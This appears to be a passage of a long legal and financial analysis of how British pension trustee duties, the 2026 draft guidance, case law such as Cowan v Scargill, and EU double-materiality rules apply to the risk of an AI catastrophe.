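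Trustees must also write a statement of investment principles, a public document that explains how they invest. Since October 2019 it has had to cover their policy on "financially material considerations". The government made this change after a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which published the outcome in *Pension trustees*. Under regulation 2(4), which the FMLC reproduces in its paper, these considerations include but are not limited to ESG matters (including climate change) that the trustees consider financially material.

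The regulations can therefore cover AI, though they don't name it, but only if the trustees think it matters to the fund. A board that has never discussed AI can publish a statement that omits it, and readers can't tell whether the trustees considered the danger and dismissed it or never thought of it.

Pension funds for council workers follow separate rules. In its 2017 guidance, the government similarly told them to consider anything financially material to their investments over the long term, depending on when the pensions fall due. A council worker who is 25 today could still be drawing a pension in the 2090s.

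### The Financial Markets Law Committee paper

The FMLC's 2024 paper contains the clearest British statement that the state of the economy is a proper concern for trustees. About two dozen lawyers, investors and academics worked on it under Sir Robin Knowles, a High Court judge, with observers from the Treasury, the DWP, the Pensions Regulator and the Law Commission. They wrote that many factors that look non-financial are financial when properly understood. In most cases, they thought, trustees balancing risk and return should consider their entire portfolio and "the economic and financial systems in which the fund exists". They added that these points were not radical.

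That reasoning isn't specific to climate change, the paper's main subject. The FMLC considered its approach relevant to other areas of sustainability, and even if AI catastrophe isn't one of them, the underlying test is whether something may affect the fund's risk or return. The paper mentions AI in a different context, as a tool that advisers may increasingly use, which the FMLC thinks makes it more important that trustees make the final decisions themselves.

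The FMLC also warns trustees, advisers and investment managers against working in "silos", which is practical advice for anyone worried about AI. A scheme may employ separate managers for shares, bonds and property, and each could reasonably regard a collapse of the whole economy as outside their mandate. Nobody would then consider it unless the trustees did.

The paper is not law, and the FMLC tells trustees not to rely on it as advice. British judges have also had few chances to test it. Solicitors Journal's *Clarifying fiduciary duties in pension investments* describes the case law as "surprisingly historic and limited". A judge would probably read the paper with respect because of the people behind it, but could still take a narrower view.

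### From an amendment to guidance

Campaigners wanted more legal certainty. ShareAction, a charity that campaigns for responsible investment, argues in *Clarifying pensions fiduciary duty* that the current law is unclear, so pension schemes can't be confident of their legal basis for considering wider issues. This can be true even if the FMLC is right that the principle is unremarkable, since a trustee may accept the principle and still not know what it permits in a particular decision. In a consultation response, UKSIF (2026), the trade body for sustainable finance in Britain, listed several barriers to considering systemic risks, including uncertainty over fiduciary duty, trustees' limited capacity and practical understanding, and complicated reporting rules.

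ShareAction developed its proposal with the Impact Investing Institute, a non-profit, and Andy Lewis and Stuart O'Brien, two lawyers at the pensions law firm Sackers who had both worked on the FMLC paper. The Institute's *A simple change in the law would unlock a better future* describes a clause in the Pension Schemes Bill that would have required ministers to clarify fiduciary duty by regulation, and draft wording that would have amended the 2005 regulations.

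The Labour MP Liam Byrne tabled the amendment in 2025, according to the pensions magazine IPE. According to mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty*, 34 MPs from several parties backed it. The amendment would have allowed trustees to consider system-level factors, the reasonably foreseeable effects of their investments on standards of living, and members' views.

Instead, the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, announced on 3 December 2025 that the government would develop statutory guidance. The guidance would cover the factors in the amendment, including the meaning of systemic risks (Mayer Brown, *Issues Affecting All Schemes*, 2026). In January Bell told the UK Parliament that it would help trustees take account of "system level risks, such as climate related risks". In February he said it would clarify how trustees can apply their existing duties (Parallel Parliament,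 *Pension Schemes Bill*, 2026).

Guidance is weaker than an amendment for a trustee who faces a lawsuit, because a judge must apply a regulation, but the law prevails over guidance that goes further than the law it explains. In January 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May wrote in its *Pensions Essentials* (2026) that guidance on systemic risks and living standards could go beyond what the firm then thought trustees needed to take into account.

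### The draft guidance of November 2026

The government published the draft on 5 November 2026. Knowles, who had chaired the FMLC's group, also chaired the group that wrote the draft, and the two groups' documents take a similar approach. Conway reports that, under the draft, financially material considerations can arise at the level of a single investment, the portfolio, the economy or the whole system, and that they include both direct and indirect risks.

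An AI catastrophe could cause harm at any of these levels. A lawsuit against a developer would hurt a single investment. If a fund's shares, property and loans all depend on AI spending, its whole portfolio is at risk. Mass unemployment would damage the economy, and an AI-aided attack that disabled several large banks at once would threaten the financial system. A fund would then lose money directly on its bank shares and indirectly on its shares in a supermarket chain that could no longer take payments or pay its suppliers.

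The British draft is meant to give trustees confidence to consider long-term, systemic and qualitative factors that could affect investment results, even if the risks are uncertain or hard to quantify. A trustee who can describe how an AI disaster would damage the fund, but cannot quantify its likelihood, has a good case under the draft. The same trustee would struggle to meet the "provable financial performance" standard in the American Airlines injunction.

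The drafters give climate change, biodiversity loss, technological developments and wider economic resilience as examples of potentially material factors. "Technological developments" plainly includes AI but doesn't specify which aspects of it matter. A trustee could cite the phrase to justify studying the risk of a catastrophe, selling shares in a translation company that AI is putting out of business, or buying more shares in AI developers, since the guidance also covers long-term investment opportunities.

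Trustees keep their discretion over which factors are relevant to their scheme. The drafters expect them to identify the relevant considerations, assess the evidence, challenge advisers where necessary, record their reasons, and make proportionate decisions based on appropriate evidence and advice. Trustees of a small scheme who are worried about AI might ask their investment consultant to work through one severe scenario, then record in the minutes why they did or did not change anything afterwards.

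The draft also encourages stewardship, and collaboration between schemes on systemic risks that one scheme cannot manage alone, though whether such collaboration works is a separate question. This encouragement is the most valuable part of the draft for a universal owner, because it treats reducing a danger at its source as a way of managing financial risk.

The DWP insists that the guidance creates no new duties, but trustees may not ignore a risk they consider material, so permission to weigh such a risk is close to a duty to do so. Before the draft appeared, Sustainable Investor expected the government to tell trustees that they can, and by implication should, take the wider view. The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace schemes, had already gone further. In *Why managing systemic risk is core to trusteeship* (2025), the regulator's climate and sustainability lead, Mark Hill,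 wrote that trustees have a duty to understand and manage systemic risks where these are financially material. Hill named climate change and the loss of nature, and did not mention AI.

### The Regulator on AI concentration

When the Regulator did turn to AI as an investment risk, it was concerned about concentration. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) dates the guidance to 22 October. Its premise is that a portfolio can look diversified and still depend heavily on AI, because AI has spread across so many industries. The Regulator's announcement, which Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reproduces, lists what it expects of trustees:

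1. Assess the portfolio's total exposure to AI, direct and indirect, across all types of asset.
2. Use scenario analysis to test how the portfolio would cope with "severe but plausible" market stress.
3. Review whether diversification would still work if correlations changed in a downturn.
4. Challenge advisers and managers on how market developments could affect the scheme.
5. Take proportionate action that suits the scheme's circumstances.

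A £1 billion scheme might hold £400 million in a global share index, with a third of that, about £133 million, in companies whose prices depend on AI. It might also have £60 million in an infrastructure fund that owns data centres and £40 million in loans to the firms that build them. Three managers might each report a modest position, but together about £233 million, or 23% of the scheme's assets, would be exposed to AI.

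The expectation about correlations concerns the weakness in the diversification formula. Diversification would reduce the fund's risk less in a crash if correlations between companies rose. If they rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the volatility of the 1,000-company fund would rise from about 15% to about 23%, even if no individual company became more volatile.

Yet most of the guidance doesn't depend on the view that systemic risk is a financial factor. Reducing concentration is ordinary diversification, and an American trustee who thinks that only members' financial benefits count could follow all five expectations without contradicting that view.

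A week later, on 29 October, the Regulator published guidance on schemes' own use of AI. Tapper (2026), in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*, reports that the guidance warns of new risks, including to cyber security, and that the Regulator expects trustees to know enough to ask the right questions but not to be AI experts. There is a clear need for such guidance, since 76% of the 61 British DB schemes in a survey by the consultancy Aon reported some use of AI by trustees. But it covers how schemes run themselves, so trustees could follow both sets of guidance fully and never discuss an AI catastrophe.

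### How far the British texts reach

Three events of increasing severity show the differences. In the mildest, AI share prices fall by 60%. In the next, an AI-aided cyberattack stops payments or electricity across several countries for weeks. In the worst, AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, and nobody can stop them.

| Text | Fall in AI share prices | Severe cyberattack | Loss of control over AI |
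|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 regulations | Yes, if trustees consider it material | Yes, if trustees consider it material | Possible, but trustees can easily judge it immaterial |
| FMLC paper | Yes, as ordinary investment risk | Yes, as a danger to economic and financial systems | By the same reasoning, if it could affect the fund |
| November 2026 draft guidance | Yes | Yes, as a systemic risk | Arguably, as an uncertain risk from technology |
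| Regulator's AI concentration guidance | Yes, this is its purpose | Only through the effect on markets | Probably not |

The cyberattack is the strongest case for this view of the law because no choice of shares would protect a fund from it, the damage would reach companies in every industry, and investors can picture how the losses would spread. Trustees would have little trouble explaining to a court why they had considered it. The attack could also stop the scheme from paying pensions, which makes the Regulator's concern with cyber security relevant.

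Loss of control over AI is a harder case under the Regulator's concentration guidance, which has trustees test "severe but plausible" conditions. An adviser who finds loss of control implausible will leave it out. The test also concerns stressed markets, so it cannot cover an event after which there are no markets. The draft guidance gives much better support to trustees who choose to examine loss of control, because it covers systemic risks, uncertain risks and technology together. It would be much less help to members who complained that their trustees had ignored the danger, because trustees decide what is relevant to the scheme, and few will have received advice that treats loss of control as material.

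### Lower yields

The main political objection is that trustees could use systemic risk to justify worse investments. On 17 November 2026 Peter Bedford, a Conservative MP, asked the government what statutory assessment it had made of the effect on pension pots if trustees moved money into lower-yielding investments under the draft's "systemic risk" provision. According to UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), Bell replied on 23 November that the draft clarifies existing duties, that a broad group of experts developed it, and that trustees still make the investment decisions. He did not mention any assessment. In a companion question on UK Parliament's website, Bedford asked how the guidance would keep members' direct financial interests above political objectives, and Bell gave an identical answer.

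The reply is correct but incomplete. If the guidance changes nothing in law, trustees can't use it to justify an investment that the law would otherwise forbid. But Bell also said that it creates no new "protections", so a trustee who relies on it has no safe harbour of the kind the US Labor Department has proposed for choosing 401(k) funds. Bedford was concerned about how trustees behave. Guidance that makes them more confident is supposed to change what they do, and it is reasonable to ask what that will cost.

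Choosing investments for their wider effects could cost savers a substantial amount. Someone who saves £5,000 a year for forty years at 4% above inflation ends up with about £475,000 in today's money. If such investments reduce the return to 3.8%, the pot is about £453,000, or 4.6% smaller. If an AI catastrophe just before retirement would halve the pot, those investments would have to make the catastrophe about nine percentage points less likely to make up for the lower return. That is far more than any one scheme could hope to achieve.

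The calculation changes if the lower-yielding investments would hold their value in a catastrophe. They then work like insurance, and the member benefits even if the investments do nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. They would break even at about a 9% chance of catastrophe, assuming they avoided the whole loss. That is still expensive insurance, but trustees routinely buy this kind by holding government bonds, and the justification doesn't depend on a theory of universal ownership.

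Bedford's objection is much weaker against stewardship. A £10 billion fund that spends £50,000 a year on staff time for votes and meetings about AI gives up 0.0005% of its assets. Its shares earn the same return however it votes, except for any effect on the companies themselves. The sensible version of this view is therefore that trustees should hold much the same investments and use their influence differently.

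### Growth, and the limits of a financial argument

The universal-owner argument can also count against AI safety measures, because a universal owner gains from anything that makes the whole economy more productive, and AI may do that. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and a safety measure delays the gain by one year. The economy would then be about 0.5% smaller in every later year than without the delay. If the fund's value follows the economy, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an equally lasting 30% loss by more than about 1.7 percentage points. A targeted measure, such as testing a model before release, might cost far less than a year's growth and be easy to justify, but a general pause on AI would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

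Critics also complain that almost anything can affect the economy. ShareAction wants trustees to be able to consider investing in the British economy, health, skills and the environment. Bell has linked active ownership with raising investment, and a government that wants pension money for its own projects could use systemic risk as a convenient reason to ask for it. The draft's requirements of proportion, evidence and advice are meant to limit such claims. They apply unevenly to AI catastrophe, because its potential effect on a portfolio is larger and more obvious than that of, say, poor vocational training, but its likelihood is much harder to establish.

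The last limitation is that a portfolio cannot lose more than its full value. A trustee who considers only the portfolio must therefore treat human extinction as only twice as bad as a collapse that permanently halves every market. That trustee should prefer cutting the risk of the collapse by three percentage points over cutting the risk of extinction by one, though very few members would agree.

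## The view that members' interests include the world they retire into

Few people would think of human extinction as a loss on their pension fund, so supporters of the third view conclude that a duty to serve members' best interests must cover more than the fund's value. They would let trustees consider whether members will live to retire and what their lives will be like if they do.

### What the money is for

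A pension's value to a member depends on what it can buy. A retired member might have a defined benefit pension of £20,000 a year that rises with prices by up to 2.5% a year, a common cap in Britain. If an AI-aided attack on ports and power grids pushed prices up by 25% in a year, the pension would rise to £20,500, which would buy what £16,400 bought before. The scheme would have paid every pound it promised, so its accounts might show nothing wrong.

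Deaths distort the accounts further, because they reduce what a scheme owes. A scheme that owes pensions worth £1 billion and holds £950 million is 95% funded. If a pandemic kills a tenth of its members, spread evenly across ages, and its assets lose 5%, the scheme then owes £900 million and holds about £902 million, ignoring pensions for surviving spouses. It is now fully funded, so a trustee who looked only at funding would conclude that the pandemic had improved the scheme's position.

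The wording of British law leaves some room for this argument. The 2005 regulations require trustees to invest in the "best interests" of members and beneficiaries, and "interests" is broader than "benefits", the word in the US statute that the Supreme Court read as financial. The Impact Investing Institute argues that members' real outcomes depend on the world they retire into. Opponents answer that a scheme exists to pay pensions, so only members' interests in their pensions count. In the leading English case, the judge mostly agreed with the opponents.

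### The miners' pension fund

In the early 1980s the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme had about £3 billion and ten trustees. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, appointed five, and the National Union of Mineworkers appointed the other five. The union's trustees, led by its president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold those it had, and kept out of industries that competed with coal, such as oil and gas. The board's trustees sued. ICLR's report of the case, *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others*, records nine days of hearings before Sir Robert Megarry in March and April 1984, when the miners' strike had just begun.

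Scargill, who argued his own case, said that the restrictions would help the coal industry and that the fund's members depended on it. Megarry disagreed, because many beneficiaries had already retired and others were widows and children who had never worked in a mine, so they would benefit little from the industry's prosperity. He thought any gain to the beneficiaries, as distinct from the general public, was "far too speculative and remote". He concluded that the union trustees were simply carrying out union policy.

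In *Cowan v Scargill*, Megarry held that trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, and that where a trust exists to provide financial benefits, those interests are *normally* financial. People often shorten this to the proposition that financial return is trustees' sole concern, as *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* does, but Megarry left an exception. He accepted that if all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral views who condemned alcohol, tobacco and armaments, larger returns from those industries might not benefit them. He expected such cases to be very rare and placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone claiming one.

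One of Megarry's objections to the miners' plan would not apply to an AI catastrophe, which would reach pensioners, widows and children as surely as working members. His objection that the benefit was too remote is harder to overcome. He considered an American case, *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978), in which the benefit was much less remote. In 1975 New York City was close to bankruptcy, and its teachers' pension fund agreed to buy $860 million of city bonds that few other investors wanted. Some members sued, but the court upheld the purchase because the city was the fund's main contributor, the fund would have run out of money within about ten years without it, and the trustees had acted for the fund's sake and not to save the city.

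A trustee who wanted to help prevent an AI disaster could cite *Withers* as a lawful use of pension money to prevent a disaster. But the New York trustees could see the bankruptcy coming and knew their money would help prevent it, while few trustees could say that they see an AI disaster coming or know their money would help prevent one.

Megarry was also less strict about trustees' motives than American judges have been. The case note *Cowan v Scargill and Others* quotes his opinion that trustees who make a decision on mistaken grounds would not be liable if good reasons for it existed all along, "for the decision itself was right". An English trustee who voted for an AI safety proposal purely out of fear for humanity might therefore avoid liability if the vote also made financial sense. Writing down the financial reasons beforehand would still be wiser, since the FMLC classifies factors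 by the trustee's motive.

### The two-stage test

*Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* notes that some critics find no authority or doctrinal basis for Megarry's decision, and that the Law Commission has suggested it could be disregarded. According to the Commission's *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*, financial return should be trustees' "predominant concern", but the law is flexible enough to allow subordinate concerns. The Commission's 2014 test lets trustees take these into account on two conditions. They need good reason to believe that members feel the same way, and the decision must not expose the fund to a significant loss.

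The Commission prescribed no single way to find out what members think, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes, but it gave examples. Trustees can assume that members object to a company that makes cluster bombs, because international conventions ban them. On other subjects, trustees may survey members. They don't need unanimity, as long as most members object to an investment and the rest don't mind. Where members clearly disagree, the Commission expected courts to prefer that trustees keep to financial factors rather than take sides.

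IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, and ICSWG, a group of investment consultants, told the Commission that its test did not seem workable and that trustees were confused about what they had to consider on climate and other ESG risks. UKSA (2026), an association of private shareholders, proposes letting trustees pursue non-financial ESG goals if these help members financially or cost them nothing, or if members demonstrably agree with the goals. Members' agreement could then justify more than a small financial cost, which it can't under the Commission's test. But trustees would have to demonstrate that agreement, rather than just have good reason to expect it.

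### What the Supreme Court endorsed

In 2016 the British government told council pension funds not to use their investments to boycott foreign countries or the British defence industry, unless the government had imposed sanctions. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign, a pressure group, challenged the instruction and won in April 2020 by three judges to two. Scottish Legal News' *England* quotes Lord Wilson, who reasoned that ministers could direct how funds approach investment decisions but not which investments they avoid: "HOW does not include WHAT". According to 11KBW (2020), a barristers' chambers, the two dissenting judges thought ministers could consider the wider public interest, partly because local authorities must cover any shortfall in the fund.

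Parliament later restored much of the power ministers had lost. A 2022 Act lets them issue guidance telling public service schemes not to make investment decisions that conflict with British foreign and defence policy. A council fund's decision to sell shares in a maker of AI weapons could go against such guidance even if every member supported the sale.

The two-stage test came up because the government's guidance contained a version of it. The judges spoke of the test with approval, but they did not need to do so to decide the case. 11KBW concluded that the court had effectively endorsed the Law Commission's analysis, though many pension lawyers would be less confident of that.

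The judges discussed a slightly different version of the Commission's test. *Palestine Solidarity and Another, Regina (on The Application of)*, a case note, quotes Lord Carnwath's version, in which trustees need good reason to think that members "would support their decision", and the decision must not involve "significant risk of financial detriment". Both differences could matter for AI. A member may share the trustees' fear of AI without supporting a decision to sell Microsoft shares. And a vote that is certain to cost a £10 billion fund £1 million easily passes the Commission's test, because the loss is tiny, but on a literal reading it fails Lord Carnwath's, because the risk of some loss is 100%. The judges probably did not intend either difference, but a member who sued could still rely on them.

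### Why charities have more freedom

Two years later, in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission*, the High Court allowed two charities to exclude investments that were incompatible with the Paris climate agreement, even though this might reduce their returns. The exclusions covered more than half of all listed companies. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a Cambridge law note, describes the decision as giving charity trustees broader discretion over non-financial considerations than lawyers had thought they had.

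The law firm Bates Wells' *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* covers the ten principles that Mr Justice Michael Green set out in the case. Charity trustees must weigh how seriously an investment conflicts with the charity's purposes against the risk of financial detriment. If they do this properly and adopt a reasonable and proportionate policy, nobody can criticise them for it, even if a court would have chosen differently. Green allowed a serious conflict to justify a serious loss, but under the Law Commission's test for pension trustees, a significant loss cannot be justified however many members agree.

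A charity that works to prevent AI disasters could use this ruling to refuse shares in AI developers, because holding them might conflict with its purpose. A pension trustee might argue by analogy that the scheme exists to support people in old age, and that investing in a company whose products might stop them from reaching old age conflicts with that purpose. The argument would probably fail, because both charities in the case had environmental aims, while a pension scheme's purpose is to pay pensions.

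### Living costs in the draft guidance

As Conway reported, the draft guidance of November 2026 lets trustees weigh living costs in retirement wherever the financial connection is credible, so they would not have to rely on members' opinions. If a court accepted that approach, higher prices after a disaster would count as a financial matter, and the two-stage test would not apply.

The condition is easier to meet for some decisions than for others. Trustees who worry that an AI-aided attack would raise prices could buy government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The financial connection is obvious, because the bonds would pay members more when they needed it. Justifying a vote for a safety proposal to prevent the attack takes a longer chain of reasoning. The vote must influence the company, the company's precautions must make an attack less likely, and the attack must be one that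 would have raised the prices members pay. Each step is plausible, but trustees would need evidence for all of them.

Solicitors Journal draws a related distinction between "outside-in" risk, the effect of a systemic danger on the scheme, and "inside-out" risk, the scheme's own contribution to that danger. It finds decisions about inside-out risk particularly hard to reconcile with narrow readings of trustees' duties. The bonds deal with outside-in risk, and the vote deals with inside-out risk.

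Living costs also account for only part of the harm an AI catastrophe would do to members, since people who die in one have no living costs. Trustees who want to consider a catastrophe that would kill members, for those members' sake, need another justification, and in British law the two-stage test is the most likely one.

The draft carries less weight than its supporters first hoped. The government had promised statutory guidance, but by July 2026 it planned a non-statutory version because of objections in the House of Lords, according to *Pensions Bulletin 2026/28* (2026) from the pension consultants LCP. There is also little sign that trustees would have to use it. On 24 November Peter Bedford, the Conservative MP who had pressed the government about lower yields, asked what legal advice it had on whether trustees would be in breach if they declined to act on ESG factors that nobody can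 quantify. In an answer UK Parliament published three days later, Torsten Bell said that the draft adds no duties and that trustees remain responsible for their own judgement, but he did not say whether any such advice existed.

### The NatWest Cushon advice

NatWest Cushon and its lawyers, Eversheds Sutherland, had reached a similar position in March 2025. NatWest Cushon runs a master trust, a single DC scheme that many unrelated employers use. The trust held £3.1 billion at the time, according to Net Zero Investor's *UK master trust seeks pension minister's backing to review fiduciary duty*. The advice was that trustees may reasonably take members' future standard of living into account, according to Pensions Age's *'Groundbreaking' legal opinion provides further clarity on fiduciary duty rules*. The usual approach is instead to seek the best risk-adjusted return, measured by the likely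 size of members' pots or incomes.

Quietroom's *The legal opinion reshaping UK pension investment*, based on a talk by Julius Pursaill about the same advice, says trustees "must" consider the standard of living. The difference between this and Pensions Age's milder version determines whether members could complain about a trustee who ignored AI catastrophe. The milder version is safer to rely on, because neither the current regulations nor Bell's answers support a new obligation.

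The advice was meant to help trustees put more money into British private companies and projects to support economic growth. It is a paid legal opinion, and no court has tested it. Its arithmetic is sound. A member whose pot is 3% smaller but who retires into a country where prices are 4% lower can buy about 1% more. But a £3.1 billion fund, about a thousandth of Britain's annual output, can't lower national prices by anything like 4%. All private-sector schemes together might have a noticeable effect, but each trustee decides for one scheme.

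The same reasoning could support opposite policies on AI. One trustee could buy data centres because AI will make Britain richer and care cheaper by the time members retire, while another could oppose them because faster AI development makes a disaster more likely. Both would be considering members' standard of living, and the advice gives no way to choose between them.

### Putting an AI decision to the test

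Suppose the trustees of a British DC scheme with £2 billion in global shares believe that the leading AI developers are recklessly risking members' lives. Their motive is not financial, so they must pass the two-stage test. They are considering three responses.

The first is to sell every listed company that builds the most advanced AI systems. If these make up 15% of the portfolio and beat everything else by five percentage points in a year, the sale costs members £15 million, or 0.75% of the fund. Ten such years would leave members' pots about 7% smaller. AI shares could also crash, in which case the sale would save money, but the second condition concerns the *risk* of significant detriment, and a possible gain doesn't remove that risk. This response probably fails.

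The second is to sell a single developer that makes up 0.5% of the portfolio. On the same assumptions, this costs £500,000, or 0.025% of the fund, and almost certainly passes the financial condition. The third is to keep all the shares and vote for safety proposals, which costs almost nothing. Under this test, trustees can therefore sell a small holding for members' sake, but they can act against the large companies whose systems worry them most only by voting.

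The other condition is that members agree. Polls suggest that the concern is widespread, at least in the United States. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. Trustees in Britain would want British figures, ideally for their own members, since software engineers may see the risk differently from nurses.

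Under the Commission's wording, a majority like that is a reasonable start, because members need only share the concern. It is much weaker evidence under Lord Carnwath's wording. Neither survey question mentions pensions, shares or money, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival may be unwilling to give up £10 a month for a small chance of improving the odds.

Members who share the fear can also disagree about what to do. If 73 of every 100 members were worried about AI, 25 might want the fund to sell its AI shares, 28 might want it to keep them and vote for safety measures, and 20 might want it to leave the matter to governments. No response would have the support of even a third of members. The Commission's advice to keep out of members' disagreements seems to apply here, even though most of them agree about the danger.

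Trustees could ask members directly. A useful survey would name the decision and its likely cost, for example by asking whether members would accept a pension pot that might be 1% smaller in return for excluding certain companies. Most members ignore such surveys. If 3,000 of 50,000 reply and 80% of them say yes, only 2,400 people, less than 5% of the membership, have expressed support, and those who replied probably care more about AI than the rest. That might still amount to "good reason" for a decision that costs little, such as a vote, but it would be weak support for an expensive one. In a US private plan, the proposed rule would remove the existing permission to consider workers' preferences when choosing funds.

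### Survival as a common interest

A more ambitious argument does not require surveying members. Members disagree about tobacco, oil and Israel, but practically all of them want to stay alive. Trustees can therefore be sure that preventing extinction serves every member's interest, perhaps more sure than they can be about any other non-financial aim. Megarry's example of strict moralists depended on their sharing an unusual set of beliefs, which the wish to survive does not require.

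This view is partly right. A shared wish to survive meets the Commission's first condition better than most ethical causes do, and it answers the complaint that trustees would be imposing their own morality. But it does not settle what trustees may do. Members also want to avoid house fires, but trustees may not spend the fund on smoke alarms, even though alarms would save lives more predictably than most investment decisions about AI.

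It also differs from Megarry's example. His moralists objected to receiving money from certain industries, so a fund that sells its tobacco shares satisfies them whatever happens to tobacco sales. Members who want to survive gain nothing from selling shares unless it makes a disaster less likely. A trustee who relies on survival therefore needs some reason to think the response will work, while one who relies on members' consciences need only know what members object to.

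Members' interests in survival can conflict. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would make a fatal disaster half a percentage point less likely, but would also delay a new heart treatment. A healthy 30-year-old member, whose chance of dying in any given year is well below 0.1%, would gain from the delay. A 70-year-old member with heart disease has a 6% chance of dying each year, which the treatment would halve. The delay would add three percentage points to her risk of death and remove only half a point, so she should oppose it. Under *Cowan v Scargill*, trustees must treat different classes of beneficiaries impartially, so they can't simply adopt the younger member's position on behalf of everyone.

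The two members' interests differ less over precautions that cause little delay. If a developer spent two weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make a pathogen, the delay in treatment would lower the older member's chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point. She would benefit overall if the tests reduced the chance of a fatal disaster by more than that. Trustees who voted for such tests could cite an interest that both members share, but they would still need to estimate how much the tests would help.

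## The view that effects on the world count in their own right

Testing AI models to see whether they could help someone make a pathogen would protect far more people outside a pension fund than inside it. On the widest of the four views, trustees may count those people for their own sake, even if neither the fund nor its members gain anything. EU law comes nearest to this view through the principle of double materiality. Most of the EU rules that use the principle concern what companies and investors publish, however, and only one concerns how pension funds invest. (Many European funds are foundations or companies, not trusts, but their boards do the work of trustees.)

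### One developer, seen from both sides

Suppose a European fund with €50 billion owns 0.1% of a listed AI developer worth €200 billion, a stake of €200 million. Criminals use the developer's model to shut down hospitals in three countries. Five thousand patients die, and the attack does €40 billion of damage. The developer's shares fall by 30% as customers leave and victims sue.

Under financial materiality, only the fall in the shares counts. The fund loses €60 million, or 0.12% of its assets, which it could regain on an ordinary day in the markets. Double materiality also counts the deaths and the €40 billion. The shares needn't fall just because the attack does harm, and they might even rise if nobody could trace it to the developer and hospitals responded by buying the developer's security software.

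The gap grows with the size of the disaster. Shareholders have limited liability, so the developer's owners cannot lose more than their €200 billion on its shares. If an attack did €5 trillion of damage, at least €4.8 trillion would fall outside those shares. A universal owner would bear some of that through its other holdings, but most of it would fall on others.

### Two reasons for counting the other side

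The ethical reason arises because members profit from the developer. A member who held the shares herself would have a moral reason not to make money from recklessness that endangers strangers, and handing her savings to trustees doesn't remove that reason. Belonging to a different pension doesn't make a stranger's life matter less. Trustees have promised to look after their members, but lawyers and company directors make similar promises, and those promises don't permit them to endanger everyone else.

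Opponents reply that reducing catastrophic AI risk is a job for governments, and that members who feel strongly can give away their own money. This reply is weaker where membership is compulsory, as it is in many Dutch industries, because workers can't avoid owning the shares. But compulsory membership also binds colleagues who don't want to pay for other people's safety.

The practical reason to weigh effects on the world is that harm to others often comes before losses to investors. Doctors had linked asbestos to lung disease decades before lawsuits drove Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, into bankruptcy in 1982. An investor who followed the workers' health would have had a long warning. For AI, the equivalent would be test results showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Such results can appear well before the share price moves.

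Someone who holds the narrowest view could fully accept the practical reason, since an investor who tracks harm to predict losses is still pursuing returns. Only the ethical reason implies that trustees should care about harm that will never affect the fund.

### What companies must report

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), an EU law of 2022, requires large companies to report how environmental and social matters affect them and how they affect people and the environment. It would originally have covered about 50,000 companies. In 2025 the EU began cutting it back through a package called Omnibus I. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* records a vote of 531 to 69 to postpone the dates from which the directive applies.

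Parliament then voted by 382 to 249 to limit the duty to companies with more than about 1,750 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to European Pensions' *Pension sector supports EU push to cut sustainability reporting; urges reliable data*. The final agreement, in December 2025, kept double materiality but applied it to far fewer companies, with the limits set at 1,000 employees and €450 million. Pension associations welcomed the cuts but warned that funds would still need reliable data.

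A limit based on staff numbers is a poor fit for AI, because a developer with 800 employees falls outside the directive regardless of its revenue or what its models can do.

None of the ten subject standards that the Commission adopted in 2023, and has since begun simplifying, deals with AI. But companies must also report serious effects that the standards leave out, and the test for seriousness suits catastrophes well. A company judges a possible harm by its likelihood and its severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. Where human rights are at stake, severity takes precedence over likelihood. A small chance of millions of deaths would therefore be hard to leave out, although the developer makes the first assessment and has an incentive to describe the chance as negligible.

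### What investors must disclose

The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has applied since 2021 to fund managers, insurers and pension funds. They must explain how they handle environmental, social and governance risks, and many must also report the main harms their investments do, called "principal adverse impacts". The 18 current mandatory indicators of these impacts include carbon emissions, hazardous waste and involvement in banned weapons, but none measures anything about AI.

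The EU is replacing these rules. Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 19 November (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026). Products will fall into three categories, called sustainable, transition and ESG basics (Sustainability Online, *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products*, 2026). At least 70% of a product's investments must fit its category's strategy, and the product must exclude harmful sectors (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, 2026). The rules will apply two years after their official publication (Haberler, *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı*, 2026), so the 2021 version will remain in force until late 2028 at the earliest.

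The Commission had proposed removing the existing requirements on adverse impacts. Going into the final talks, the governments wanted to keep a core set of indicators but require only the three most relevant to each product, according to Frank Bold's *Why the Council's mandate on SFDR 2.0 is a huge step backwards* (2026). Parliament's economic committee wanted stronger indicators for products and some firm-wide reporting by investment firms, as Eurosif (2026), the European association for sustainable finance, reported in September.

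Eurosif complained that neither side had proposed criteria for products with social aims. This matters for AI because preventing mass deaths is much closer to a social aim than to an environmental one. Eurosif also objected that both sides wanted to exempt alternative investment funds sold only to professional investors. These include the private equity and venture capital funds through which a pension fund is most likely to own part of an unlisted AI developer, so the exemption would leave trustees with less information about the holdings they already find hardest to examine.

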